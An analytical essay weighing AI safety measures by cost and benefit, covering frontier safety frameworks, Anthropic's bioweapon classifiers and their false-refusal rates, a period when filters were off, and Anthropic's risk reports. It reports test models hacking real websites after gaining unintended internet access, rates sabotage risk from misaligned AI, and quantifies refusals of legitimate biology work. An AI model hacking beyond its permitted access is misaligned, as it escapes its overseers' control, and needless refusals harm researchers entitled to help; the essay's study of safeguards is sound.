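After promising at a 2024 summit in Seoul to state what risks they would not tolerate, twelve companies published safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored these documents against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that adopted its peers' best provision on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

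No company scored above 25 percent for defining how much risk it would tolerate, and none stated a probability together with a severity. Some did put numbers on severity:

| Company | What it wrote | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism | Probability; any limit for loss of control |
| OpenAI | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Probability |
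| Google DeepMind | "Heightened risk of severe harm" | Probability, and a definition of either adjective |
| Meta | Named outcomes to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from fraud; safeguards should reduce risk to "moderate" levels | Probability, and a definition of "moderate" |

None of these limits could be plotted as a point on the chart. xAI's specifies 100 deaths for the horizontal axis but no probability for the vertical axis, and a 1-in-10 chance of 100 deaths is very different from a 1-in-10-million chance.

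The numbers imply prices, although neither company presents them that way. xAI treats 100 deaths and $1 billion as equally serious, which implies about $10 million per death, somewhat less than the Department of Transportation's $14.2 million. OpenAI pairs thousands of casualties with hundreds of billions of dollars, which implies roughly $100 million per casualty. These are round figures, and probably nobody at either company calculated the prices. Still, it would be hard for a company to publish such a definition if it objected to pricing lives.

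Stelling and colleagues judged only what companies promise in their frameworks. A careful company that writes little scores badly, and a company can score well and then break its promises. xAI released Grok 4 without the safety report that its framework had led readers to expect. The ranking also depends on the criteria. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind in this study, but another assessment, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Anthropic's score is for a policy that the company replaced in February 2026. None of this affects the finding about probabilities, which anyone can check by reading the frameworks.

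The vagueness may be partly deliberate. Under California's SB 53, a large developer can face a fine of up to $1 million for violating its own framework. A company can more easily dispute an alleged violation if it promised to avoid "severe" risks than if it promised to keep a risk below 1 in 100,000. The Code's demand for measurable criteria should make it harder for companies to be this vague in Europe, if the AI Office insists on such criteria.

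### A limit compared with a price

Suppose a hospital triage system handles a million patients a year and prevents 50 deaths by spotting emergencies that nurses miss. It also misreads a rare heart condition. For the 2,000 patients who have the condition, the system adds a 1-in-1,000 chance of death, so it causes about two deaths a year among them. Overall, the system reduces deaths by about 48 a year.

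HSE considers a risk to the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year for each person, and a limit set at that level would not allow this. The provider would have to protect the heart patients, perhaps by having a doctor see each of them, or withdraw the system. Pricing would often lead to the same decision. If the doctors cost $10 million a year, or $5 million per death averted, strict balancing would also require them. The two methods lead to different decisions when the remedy is expensive. If the doctors cost $100 million a year, or $50 million per death averted, strict balancing would not require them, and the 2,000 patients would remain at ten times the limit. The limit would still require the provider to protect them or withdraw the system.

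But if the provider can't pay and withdraws the system, 48 more people die each year than if it had stayed in use. Koessler and colleagues reply that regulators should consider benefits when they set a limit, even though companies may not cite them in their defence afterwards. A regulator could then allow more risk from a triage system than from a shopping assistant, but it would need a way to compare lives at risk with benefits. Maritime regulators based theirs on aviation, calculating how much revenue airlines earned per death. That method would undervalue a public hospital's triage system, which may earn no revenue. Setting a limit that accounts for benefits therefore requires much of the same information as setting a price, but the regulator does the calculation once for a whole class of products instead of leaving it to each company.

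A limit by itself also requires no further effort once a product complies. If a software update cut the heart patients' added risk to 1 in 20,000, the provider could stop there, even if a $10,000 change would remove the rest. That would still leave one avoidable death every ten years. At $14.2 million per death, the change's benefit over a decade would be more than a hundred times its cost. Article 9 avoids this problem by separately requiring providers to reduce risks as far as technically feasible. In that respect it resembles the British combination of an upper limit with ALARP below it.

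A regulator chose the British limit, whereas under Article 9 as it stands, the triage provider writes its own criteria. Koessler and colleagues think regulators should set limits for AI too, because they have more legitimacy than companies and less to gain from a loose limit. If the provider chose a limit of 1 in 500, the risk to the heart patients would count as acceptable, and only the disputed words about technical feasibility would oblige it to do anything for them.

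## The cost and benefit of bioweapon filters on AI models

The EU's Code of Practice lets each company decide how much bioweapon risk from its models it will accept. Anthropic's main safeguard against that risk is a filter that blocks dangerous requests about biology, and the company has published how much computing power the filter uses and how often it refuses harmless requests by mistake. The benefit is much harder to price because it depends on the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. Anthropic's own estimates of that chance reportedly differ by a factor of 400.

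### How the filters work

The filters are classifiers, separate AI systems that sort text into harmful and harmless. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that the company trains them on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a list of rules about what its Claude models may help with. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework but not with making chemical weapons. The classifiers read a conversation as it happens. If they detect something dangerous, the system stops the answer or passes the request to a less capable model.

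Claude's training also teaches it to refuse such requests, so the filter is a second layer. In tests of the first version, described in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, the filter cut the success rate of attempts to get forbidden help from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. The risk of an attack may not have fallen by the same 95 percent, because an attacker would still have to make and release a weapon, and might get help elsewhere.

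### Computing power and mistaken refusals

Filters have become much cheaper since the first version in 2025. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, described its replacement.

| | First version (2025) | Replacement (January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Added computing | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Harmless requests refused by mistake | 0.38%, or 1 in 260 | 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000 |

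The researchers first built a classifier that read questions and answers together, which worked better than the first version but cost about 50 percent more. They then put a smaller classifier in front of it, at about a third of the cost. The smaller one read all the traffic and passed about 10 percent of it to the larger one. Many false alarms were acceptable at this stage because the smaller classifier did not refuse requests itself. With newer models and more efficient software, this arrangement cost 5.4 times less than the larger classifier alone.

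The screening itself was the largest remaining cost, so the researchers replaced the small classifier with a "probe", a simple formula applied to numbers Claude has already computed while writing its answer. The final system costs less than one-fortieth as much as the expensive classifier alone. It sends about 5.5 percent of exchanges on for the costlier check, according to United Nations University's *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent*.

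The 0.05 percent refusal rate comes from a month of traffic on one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It is an average over all users, most of whom probably never ask about dangerous biology. If 1 request in 100 concerned biology and all the mistaken refusals fell on those requests, 5 percent of biology requests would be mistakenly refused.

### The burden on biologists

Anthropic chose a much broader filter for its newer and more capable model, Fable 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company launched the model with a filter that diverted almost all biology requests to a weaker model, Opus 5. The alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months to refine the filter. In August 2026, after rewriting the filter's rules, Anthropic reported that it had cut these diversions by about 85 percent. Most questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork now reach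 Fable 5.

The filter still diverts professional research requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic accepts that Fable 5 is not yet usable for drug development. These requests are hard to filter because useful and dangerous work can look alike. For example, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed the blood pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom.

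Biologists may be losing a lot to these filters. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a test in which Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 but with looser restrictions for vetted users, designed proteins to bind to medical targets. Nearly half of its designs worked, compared with 10 to 15 percent in typical protein design. Biologists without access to Mythos 5.1 can still use the Opus models, so their loss is smaller than that comparison suggests.

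Vetting users can reduce the burden of the filters. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) disclosed that one life sciences company could exempt up to 10,000 people, and that a few hundred other users had exemptions, not counting government staff with security clearances. By September, Anthropic had enrolled the first participants in a programme that gives biologists access to Mythos 5.1, but the programme was open only to American organisations.

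Some scientists have lost their accounts, a loss that a rate of mistaken refusals does not measure. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) lists biological misuse among the activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. But Common Dreams reported that Anthropic had found no concrete case of a scientist trying to do harm, and that the work may have been legitimate research into vaccines or cures. The company closed the accounts as a precaution.

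### Estimating the chance of an engineered pandemic

In February, Anthropic described how a novel biological weapon might cause a catastrophe. A well-resourced group would have to try to design one, succeed, and then release it deliberately or by accident. The company called this sequence "highly unlikely" but gave no probabilities. Its August report included them, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

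| Step | Estimated chance |
|---|---|
| A given group makes an attempt | 1% to 10% |
| The attempt produces something much worse than COVID-19 | 1% to 10% |
| The weapon is used or escapes within a decade | 5% to 20% |

Multiplying the three low figures gives 1 in 200,000 for each group, and multiplying the three high figures gives 1 in 500. Mowshowitz reports an overall range of 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. Both ends are ten times the per-group figures, which would fit about ten groups.

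Mowshowitz thinks even 1 in 50 is too low. He argues that some groups are probably already trying, that each could try more than once, and that the estimate for accidental release leaves out the historical record. He also points out that the chance of success depends on how much AI helps, so each new model could make the estimate out of date.

His objection to the first step is persuasive. Anthropic itself cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological or chemical weapons programmes. If one group is certain to make an attempt, the range for that group alone is 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 50. But a state with a weapons programme may not be trying to make something worse than COVID-19, and the top of the remaining range is still 40 times the bottom.

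An outside estimate covers a different danger, an epidemic caused by a lone attacker. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, supposes that AI adds 10 percentage points to the share of science and engineering graduates who could produce a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. It concludes that the yearly chance of such an epidemic might then rise from 0.15 percent to 1.0 percent. That would add 12,000 expected deaths a year, a loss the paper values at about $100 billion.

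It is hard to tell how close current models are to giving that much help. In one of Anthropic's trials, people had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with an unfiltered Claude Opus 4 scored 63 percent and those with only the internet scored 25 percent, but every participant made errors that would have caused the plan to fail. Opus 4 is now old, and Anthropic says Fable 5 could give an attacker significant help that is not available elsewhere.

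Experts also disagree about how far written help can replace practical laboratory skill. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that safety assessments rely too heavily on the assumption that written help can't replace this skill, which may create a false sense of security. If this is right, the low estimates are less reliable than the high ones.

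### A benefit between $0.7 billion and $284 billion

To price a filter, suppose that a catastrophe would kill 10 million people, that the filter removes a tenth of the risk, and that the VSL is $14.2 million. The benefit per decade is then

chance of catastrophe × 10 million × 1/10 × $14.2 million

If the probability is 1 in 20,000, the filter averts 50 expected deaths per decade, a benefit of $0.71 billion. If it is 1 in 50, the filter averts 20,000 expected deaths per decade, a benefit of $284 billion.

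The other assumptions also matter, though less than the probability. The assumed 10 million deaths is close to the toll of COVID-19, which killed an estimated 7 to 13 million people. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has in mind a catastrophe at least ten times worse, which would multiply both ends of the range by at least ten. The company considers human extinction from a pathogen alone implausible, so this loss has an upper limit, unlike the extinction risk that the economist Charles Jones has priced.

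Adjusting the VSL would lower the estimate instead, because most victims of a pandemic would live in countries poorer than the United States. At the British value of about $3.25 million, the range falls to between $0.16 billion and $65 billion.

No data support the assumption that the filter removes a tenth of the risk. A filter can reduce only the part of the risk that comes from its own model. A state with expert biologists may not need a commercial chatbot, or may use another company's.

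### Which safeguards pass

Suppose a company spends $5 billion a year on computing to answer 20 billion requests. A filter that increases this spending by 1 percent costs $50 million a year. If it wrongly refuses 0.05 percent of the requests and each refusal costs the user $1, that adds $10 million a year. Over a decade, the filter costs $0.6 billion in total. On the same assumptions, the 2025 version would cost $12.6 billion over a decade.

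The company could also block the use of its models for professional biology, which would cost $10 billion a decade if 100,000 biologists each lost $10,000 a year. It could delay each of 20 major releases by two months, losing $5 billion in benefits each time. Or it could keep its best models off the market, which would cost $500 billion. These costs are invented, except for the filters' percentages. The table compares each option's cost with the benefit of removing a tenth of the risk.

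| Safeguard | Cost per decade | At 1 in 20,000 | At 1 in 50 | Breaks even at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest filter | $0.6 billion | Passes | Passes | 1 in 24,000 |
| Block on professional biology | $10 billion | Fails | Passes | 1 in 1,400 |
| 2025 filter | $12.6 billion | Fails | Passes | 1 in 1,100 |
| Two-month delays | $100 billion | Fails | Passes | 1 in 140 |
| No public release | $500 billion | Fails | Fails | 1 in 28 |

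Only the latest filter passes the cost-benefit test at both the low and high estimates, because engineers made it about twenty times cheaper. Research that cuts the cost of a safeguard can therefore settle a decision that better risk estimates might not settle for years.

At the low end of the estimates, the filter's benefit only slightly exceeds its cost. A company with twice the traffic would pay $1.2 billion, which is more than the low-end benefit. A smaller company would pay less and could justify the filter more easily, although a single dangerous user could get the same help from its model. Company size matters because a filter's cost grows with the number of harmless users, while its benefit depends on a very small number of dangerous ones.

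For the safeguards in the middle of the table, a company can weight the two estimates by how plausible it finds them. The block on professional biology is justified if the company gives a weight of just over 3 percent to the estimate of 1 in 50 and the rest to the estimate of 1 in 20,000. The delays are justified if the 1 in 50 estimate gets a weight of about 35 percent. A company could therefore be fairly sure that the low estimate is right and still have good reason to block professional biology.

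The high estimate deserves a weight above 3 percent, though whether it deserves 35 percent is a matter of judgment. It comes from the company that pays for the safeguard and would profit from a lower estimate, and readers can challenge each step behind it. Critics of arguments based on unlikely catastrophes would object that anyone can justify an expensive safeguard by proposing a frightening enough number. That objection is a good one when the number has no reasoning behind it.

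ALARP uses different reasoning but leads to the same decision on the biology block. With a disproportion factor of 10, the company could refuse the block only by showing that the chance of catastrophe is below about 1 in 14,000 per decade. It could not show this, because the estimated chance ranges from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50. With a factor of 2, it would have to show that the chance is below about 1 in 2,800, which it could not do either.

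The filters also guard against known pathogens, which the table leaves out. At a VSL of $14.2 million, the 12,000 deaths a year in the lone-attacker scenario are a loss of $170 billion a year, and cutting that loss by a tenth would be worth $170 billion over a decade. Even a hundredth of that would add $1.7 billion to the benefit, which would comfortably justify the latest filter at the low end, but not the block.

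Keeping models off the market would presumably remove more than a tenth of the risk. At the high estimate, that option would pass a cost-benefit test if it removed about 18 percent. Before choosing it, a company would also have to consider what its competitors would do.

### Eleven months without filters

These sums assume the filters are running. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's blocking filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. Roughly 50,000 people generated about 133 million exchanges there, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging, so nobody was alerted.

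Anthropic later had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, read everything people had typed on the platforms in that period. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from people whose job was to test the safeguards, and 62 from others. Staff read those 62, along with 30 of the tests chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company thinks it very unlikely that the gap led to real harm.

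That conclusion is reasonable, although it relies on a model to find the conversations worth reading. More importantly, Anthropic acknowledged that the discovery made other, similar gaps seem more likely. In its February report, the company had described regular tests of whether the filters blocked the same content on different cloud services, but it had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk. In August it raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low".

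The gap affected less than 1 percent of the number of exchanges the invented company handles in a year. But share of traffic is a poor measure of lost protection, because one attacker among those 50,000 people would have mattered more than all the others. If gaps like this cancel a fifth of the filter's protection, the low estimate of its benefit against novel weapons falls to $0.57 billion, which is less than the latest filter's $0.6 billion cost.

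Looking for gaps is therefore one of the best purchases available. A team that checks every route to the model might cost $10 million a year, or $0.1 billion a decade. If it restores that lost fifth, the benefit is $0.14 billion at the low estimate and $57 billion at the high one, so the team, like the latest filter, is worth its cost at both estimates. A company that considers only how well its filter performs in tests would see no reason to hire the team.

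### Spending heavily on a few requests

A company can also reduce costs by reserving its most expensive safeguards for the riskiest requests. *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, an online essay, notes that making 0.1 percent of an AI system's actions a hundred times more expensive raises its total cost by only about 10 percent. The usual objection to costly safeguards, that a competitor without them can charge less, is much weaker if 99.9 percent of the work costs the same as before.

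The essay suggests two ways to find the critical 0.1 percent. Developers can learn to recognise the riskiest tasks, or they can design systems so that risky work happens in only a few places, as a firm lets only a few trusted employees use its bank account. One reader replied that it was unclear what the top fraction was a fraction of, and that companies already run classifiers on every request. The essay acknowledges that concentration would fail if risk were spread widely across tasks.

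Anthropic's filters save money by using an expensive classifier only on risky requests, but the savings are limited because every request has to be screened to find the risky ones. In the version with two classifiers, the cheaper one, which did this screening, accounted for about 77 percent of the total cost, even though the expensive one did the more careful work. The final version saved so much only because it used a probe that made screening almost free.

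The first check also limits how much protection the company can buy. If it sends 90 percent of dangerous requests to the second check, which catches 99 percent of those, the filter stops about 89 percent of all dangerous requests. A perfect second check would raise that to only 90 percent. Past a certain point, the company should spend its money on improving the cheap first check, which every request goes through.

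Human review is expensive enough that it has to be limited to a very small fraction of requests. If an expert charges $50 to review a request, reviewing 0.1 percent of the hypothetical company's 20 billion requests would cost $1 billion a year. Reviewing the most suspicious 0.001 percent would cost $10 million. At the low estimate, the smaller programme would pay for itself if it removed 1.4 percent of the risk from novel weapons, but the larger one would not pay for itself even if it removed all of that risk.

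Anthropic expects that a non-expert would need help with dozens of questions over weeks or months to make a biological weapon. Mowshowitz doubts this, because an attacker who is stuck on a single problem might need only one answer. If Anthropic is right, judging requests one at a time misses part of the danger, and it makes more sense to focus on the people making them, as the access programme for biologists does.

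Suppose that vetting the 100,000 biologists costs $0.25 billion a decade and restores four-fifths of the value they lose to the block, or $8 billion. At the low estimate, the block's protection is worth $0.71 billion, so the programme is worth having even if it removes all of that protection. At the high estimate, the protection is worth $284 billion, so the programme has to preserve more than 97 percent of it. The company would need to know how often its vetting admits the wrong person, and a few hundred successful exemptions could not show that the failure rate is low enough.

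## Anthropic's cost-benefit test and the comparison with competitors

The biology filter is one of many safeguards. Anthropic also has to decide whether the total risk that remains from its models is worth taking. Until February 2026, it promised to keep that risk at an acceptable level. It now publishes a judgment that the benefits of its work exceed the risks, and it may partly base that judgment on how dangerous its competitors' models are.

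### From acceptable risk to justified risk

In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (first published in 2023, updated in 2025), Anthropic promised not to train or release models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept risks "below acceptable levels". The policy listed dangerous capabilities, such as significantly helping someone with an undergraduate science degree to make a biological weapon, and matched them with sets of safeguards instead of expressing the acceptable level of risk as a probability.

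If a model reached such a capability before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic could take an interim measure that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some answers. If no interim measure was good enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model or, if the problem was security, delete it. It would also pause training any model at least as capable until the required security was in place. These rules set a limit on risk, using capabilities as a proxy for probabilities.

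Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), published in July, separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The strictest standards, which require a developer to make a "strong argument" that its models will not contribute to a catastrophe, are now recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following them on its own. Instead, it must publish a risk report every three to six months. Each report must include a "risk-benefit determination", which explains whether the company believes the benefits justify the risks, and why.

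The change is smaller than it looks in one respect, because Anthropic said in version 2.2 that it had already weighed risks and benefits when it designed its standards. But under those standards, an outsider could at least ask whether a model had crossed a threshold before its safeguards were ready. Anthropic has not said what level of risk, or how little benefit, would lead to a negative determination.

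Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve each risk report and make the final decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects most of the board. If the company's case depends heavily on marginal risk, the risk its models add beyond that of other available tools, the board and the trust must also explicitly approve the report. If Anthropic thinks the industry's total risk is high and its case relies even partly on marginal risk, it must also compare its safeguards with its competitors', explain the benefits of continuing and describe what it has done to bring about regulation.

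These are useful checks, but the company decides when they apply. An executive who wanted to avoid the extra vote would have a reason to call the total risk low rather than argue that Anthropic's share of a high risk is small.

### The February determination

The first determination takes up two sentences in a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic wrote that each danger it had prioritised posed a low risk, and that its work to date passed "a societal cost-benefit test" because it kept the company in a position to do beneficial things.

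The benefits come mainly from Anthropic's position as a leading AI company. Anthropic counted only what it contributes beyond the rest of the industry, not the benefits of AI in general. It puts extra effort into uses such as medicine and education, and gives non-profits discounts of 70 to 75 percent. It also develops safety methods and tries to make them cheap enough for competitors to copy. It believes a company can do this work properly only while building advanced models itself. Anthropic also advises governments on what AI can do, with more credibility than it would have as an outsider.

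The risks are sabotage by Anthropic's own models, research that AI automates and dangerously speeds up, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic also acknowledged a downside it could not measure. By building better models, it helps competitors who copy the models' answers or work out its methods, and attracts investment to the whole industry. The company said it was not obvious whether faster progress makes AI more or less dangerous overall. Faster progress leaves less time for safety research and regulation, but it may also preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states.

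The determination contains no figures. In an appendix, Anthropic explains how to calculate expected damages (expected loss) and says it "sometimes" makes rough estimates of them. It did not use these estimates to reach its conclusion.

Anthropic could do a rough calculation, perhaps without a VSL. Many of the benefits on its list are reductions in the risk from other companies' models, so it could express both the risks and these benefits in expected deaths. Suppose that other developers create a 2 percent chance of a catastrophe over a decade, and that Anthropic's models add 0.05 percentage points directly and another 0.04 by speeding up its competitors. To break even, Anthropic's research, example and advice would have to lower the 2 percent by 0.09 points, or about one part in 22. These figures are invented, but a critic could dispute whether one company has that much influence, which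 is much harder to do when the comparison is between "low" risks and "potentially beneficial activities".

Even a convincing comparison would not settle most of Anthropic's decisions, because it covers only the choice between the company's whole operation and having no such company. Anthropic has to decide things like whether to test a model for another month or pay for another monitor. A company could pass the overall test by a wide margin and still leave out a cheap safeguard, as a robotaxi can be far safer than a human driver and still lack a sensor worth buying.

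### Higher risk, same verdict

By August, Anthropic had raised its ratings of several risks. The verdict stayed the same.

| | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage and other misaligned behaviour by AI | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research | Very low | Low, with less confidence |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible for known weapons; low but very uncertain for new ones | Low but not negligible |
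| Cost-benefit test | Passed | Passed |

Anthropic's rating of the risk from misaligned AI rose in two steps. In April, when it assessed its model Mythos Preview, it called the risk very low but higher than for previous models. It later raised the rating to "low", citing "increased uncertainty" after incidents in tests of its models' hacking ability. According to Mowshowitz, the models had unintended access to the internet in 141,006 test runs, and in three cases they hacked real websites. Anthropic discovered this only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

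Mowshowitz would have been inclined to rate the risk "medium", and notes that the ratings do not seem to have strict definitions. Anthropic called the biological risk "low", but the accompanying estimates reached 1 in 50 per decade for one kind of catastrophe, a disaster worse than COVID-19. Few engineers would call a 1-in-50 chance of a bridge collapsing "low".

A cost-benefit test can still come out positive after the risk rises if the benefits were already much larger or have also grown. In August, Anthropic listed further benefits, including its delay of Mythos Preview, its support for safety laws and its refusal to cross certain lines on surveillance and autonomous weapons. But because it didn't say how large the benefits or the risks were, readers can't tell how much further the risk could rise before the company would change its conclusion.

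The August report also revealed an unreleased model, Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company has no plans to release it but is not slowing development overall. Mowshowitz reports that Model 2 found the cause of 62.8 percent of research problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85 percent.

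Keeping Model 2 inside the company prevents the public from misusing it, but not sabotage or dangerously fast research, which both come largely from Anthropic's internal use of models. Customers get no direct benefit from a model they can't use, so the case for running Model 2 depends on what it contributes to Anthropic's own research, some of which makes later models more capable. In a separate determination for Model 2, Anthropic would have to state how much of the model's work goes into safety.

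Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Claude now writes a "large majority" of the code Anthropic adds to its products. The company says AI has made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Under its policy, one of two signs that a model has crossed the threshold for automated research is a doubling in the pace of AI progress that automated research probably caused. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic did not think it had reached the threshold but was less confident of this than before.

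### Judging its own case

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems and introduced the idea of responsible scaling policies, reviewed the February report's section on automated research. Anthropic gave it unpublished material for the review. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its rating of "very low".

Their main concern was the evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model at the time, had done so well on most tests of independent work that they could no longer show its limits, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. It concluded that the risk from automating any kind of research was very low, based on the claim that the model could not easily do an entry-level researcher's job.

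The survey is relevant evidence because people who work with a model every day know a lot about where it fails. But the 16 employees surveyed are a small group with a stake in the company, and a model could greatly speed up research without replacing any one researcher. Anthropic (2026) had conceded that ruling out that a model had reached the threshold was becoming harder and required judgments "more subjective than we would like".

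Mowshowitz makes a broader objection to Anthropic's cost-benefit test: "Obviously they cannot be objective about this." The people who decide the answer are also the ones who would lose most from a negative one. Still, he sees some merit in the benefits Anthropic lists, and he praises the company for disclosing embarrassing failures that it could have kept secret.

He also expects AI companies to change their thresholds whenever a model crosses one in a way that seems harmless. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research in April and again in July. With the second revision, it explained that it would not count the threshold as crossed if AI merely kept overall progress from slowing down, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI, because the pace might then stay the same instead of accelerating. That is sensible if the aim is to detect a runaway acceleration,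 but it also shows that a company can adjust a limit more easily when it wrote the definition itself.

Anthropic judges its own case, but it says that third parties should ultimately decide whether developers' safety arguments are good enough. It also says that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for outside review of such reports. In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) asked governments to make developers test their most capable models, use external evaluators, disclose risks and incidents, and answer to the government.

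Until that happens, the company could submit every determination to outside reviewers. Its policy requires a full outside review only when a model has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public version of the report omits information needed to assess the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for a review at any time, but Mowshowitz notes that it did not in August.

### When a competitor goes first

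Marginal risk is the danger a model adds compared with the other tools an attacker could use. It is reasonable to measure, because if anyone can find a dangerous recipe in a library, a chatbot that repeats it adds little danger, and blocking the answer achieves little. Measuring marginal risk is different from weighing a safeguard's marginal cost against its marginal benefit, despite the similar name.

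Companies have also used the comparison to reserve the right to weaken their safeguards. In a footnote to version 2.2, Anthropic said it might do so if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection, reasoning that the extra risk from its own model would then be small. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and urge the US government to reduce it.

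OpenAI included a similar clause in the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. The clause allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI could do this only if the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, if it announced the change publicly, and if its safeguards remained stricter than the other developer's. Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, the company's adoption of the protocols depends partly on whether other companies adopt similar ones. Meta made the comparison part of its definition of danger that year, treating a model as critical only if it would "uniquely enable" one of the disasters on its list.

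OpenAI's conditions are the most careful of these because they don't let the company simply copy the least safe developer. But OpenAI would meet the last condition even if its safeguards were only slightly stricter than that developer's. If a third company then used OpenAI's weaker safeguards to justify weakening its own, the industry's standards could fall gradually.

### How small additions become a large total

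Suppose five companies each release two models a year, and every release adds the maximum allowed 10 percent to the risk that existing tools pose. At the start, the yearly chance of an attack that kills 10 million people is 1 in 100,000, so the expected loss is 100 deaths a year.

| | Releases so far | Yearly chance of the attack | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
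| After one year | 10 | 1 in 39,000 | 259 |
| After two years | 20 | 1 in 15,000 | 673 |
| After three years | 30 | 1 in 5,700 | 1,745 |

The risk has grown to more than 17 times its original level without any company breaking the rule, because each new model becomes part of the baseline against which companies measure the next one.

A fixed baseline prevents this. In version 2.2, Anthropic compared the help its models gave weapon-makers with what people could find online in 2023. If the five companies together could raise the risk no more than 50 percent above its starting level, the first four releases would comply and the fifth would not. Somebody would then have to decide which companies could use the allowance, a question that a moving baseline avoids.

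Anthropic can also catch the problem without a fixed baseline. In its February report, it defined "absolute" risk as the level that would result if every developer had models and practices like its own. A company that measures risk this way can't excuse a dangerous release by pointing to equally dangerous ones. But the policy still lets Anthropic go ahead despite a high absolute risk if the board and the trust agree.

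The problem is different for safeguards on existing models. Suppose four companies offer equally capable models, and attackers can switch freely between them. If all four models have filters, the yearly chance of the attack is 1 in 10,000. If even one has no filter, the chance is 1 in 1,000, because every attacker uses that one.

Once one company has dropped its filter, none of the other companies' filters averts any deaths on its own. If a filter costs $60 million a year, each of them should switch it off under strict balancing. Once two or more companies have switched theirs off, none can reduce the risk by switching its own back on alone. Yet if all four had filters, they would avert 9,000 expected deaths a year, a benefit of about $128 billion at a VSL of $14.2 million, for a total cost of $240 million.

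This result holds only if every attacker can and will switch models. Some will not know which models lack filters, or will use whichever model they already have. If 1 percent of the added danger comes from attackers who don't switch, one company's filter averts 90 expected deaths a year, a benefit of nearly $1.3 billion. The filter breaks even if they account for about one part in 2,100 of the added danger. A company would need very good evidence about attackers to justify dropping such a cheap safeguard on the grounds that its competitors have dropped theirs.

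The argument is stronger for expensive measures. Suppose a company without a working filter delays its model by two months, which costs $5 billion. If no attackers switched to another model, the delay would avert 1,500 expected deaths, worth $21.3 billion. The delay breaks even only if nearly a quarter of the danger comes from attackers who would not switch to a competitor's model, and a company could reasonably doubt that. A clause about competitors would be easier to defend if it covered long delays but required the company to keep cheap filters running.

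### Whether restraint makes the world less safe

Anthropic says it also stopped promising to act alone because, if one developer paused to improve safety while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. The company says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

Whether a pause would backfire depends partly on where the customers go. Suppose a careful company has 40 percent of all users and creates half as much risk per user as its competitors. If it stops and all its users move to them, the total risk rises by a quarter. If half its users stop using AI instead, the total stays the same. In general, a pause increases the risk only if

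share of users who switch > careful company's risk per user ÷ competitors' risk per user

This inequality leaves out research and political influence, but it shows a weakness in using the argument to justify weaker safeguards: the argument works only for a company that stays clearly safer than its competitors. As the company's safeguards get closer to theirs, the ratio on the right approaches 1. If its safeguards are no better, a pause cannot increase the risk in this way, even if every user switches.

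Every developer can also believe that it is the careful one. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic's success makes other companies, particularly OpenAI, push harder to catch up. If so, Anthropic can't treat its competitors' speed as fixed when it decides how fast to go.

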